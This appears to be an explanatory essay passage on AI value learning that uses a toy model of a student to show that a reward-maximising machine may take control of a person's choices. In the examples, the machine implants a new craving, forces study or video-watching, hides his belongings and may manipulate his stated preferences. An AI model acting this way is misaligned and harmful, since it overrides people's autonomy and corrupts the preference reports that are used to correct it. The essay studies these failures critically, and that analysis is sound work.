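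If a person is less than fully rational, a machine that maximises their reward always gains by taking control, because it can at least make them pursue their own goals perfectly. Even if the person is rational, an unlikely interpretation of what they want can be enough to justify control. Suppose that leaving someone alone is worth 10, but the machine could give them a new craving that is easy to satisfy. It assigns a 99 per cent probability to this being worth 9.9 to them, and a 1 per cent probability to the craving counting as what they really want, in which case satisfying it would be worth 50. The expected value of interfering is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 50, or about 10.3, so the machine interferes.

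### Keeping both readings open

It might seem safer for the machine not to decide between the readings. Here is what each policy would be worth to the student per evening if the machine thinks that k = 0.5 and k = 1 are equally likely:

| What the machine does | If k = 0.5 | If k = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 2.09 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| Makes him study every evening | 2.31 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
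| Makes him watch every evening | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A machine that maximises the average makes him watch videos every evening. If it became more than about 74 per cent sure that he was biased, it would make him study every evening instead. It would never do better by leaving him alone, because his own mixture of evenings is always worth less than whichever option has the higher average value. So being uncertain about what he wants does not by itself make a machine respect his choices. (The model also treats all evenings as alike, when he may know which ones he is too tired to study.)

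A more cautious machine could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. That regret is about 0.25 an evening for leaving him alone, 0.31 for making him watch and 0.85 for making him study, so this machine leaves him alone. But its choice depends on which readings it considers. If it also allows that k might be 0.1, studying might be worth 11.5, and the regret from leaving him alone could be 6.7 an evening. The machine would then make him study every evening. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which rewards can be arbitrarily large, so every policy has an unlimited worst case and the rule cannot choose between them.

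Somebody therefore has to decide which readings are too extreme to count. Language models may be better at this than at choosing between 0.5 and 0.6. Human judges who disagree about the student would probably still agree that 0.1 is too low, and a model trained on their writing could learn that.

### Asking the student

The machine could also ask the student. Shah describes a helpful system that would read about the task, show people its plans and revise those plans when people objected. This limits the damage from both errors, because the student can complain if the machine hides his textbooks or his videos.

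The machine can also ask him a well-timed question to learn what it can't from how he spends his evenings. If it asks him on Sunday about the following week, the benefits of both activities lie in the future, so any bias should affect them equally. In the simple model, an unbiased student would plan to study on 30 per cent of the evenings, as he does now, while a student with k = 0.5 would plan to study on about 54 per cent. After enough weeks, the machine could tell which kind of student he is.

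But to use his answers, the machine has to trust what the student plans on Sunday over what he does on Tuesday, when he puts on a video. He may be thinking more clearly on Sunday, or he may be forgetting how tired he gets, or saying what he thinks a good student would say. Most people and most language models would probably trust his Sunday answers anyway, but that is another normative assumption. It is also safer if the machine gains nothing from a particular answer, since a machine that can change what the student does can also change what he says on Sunday.
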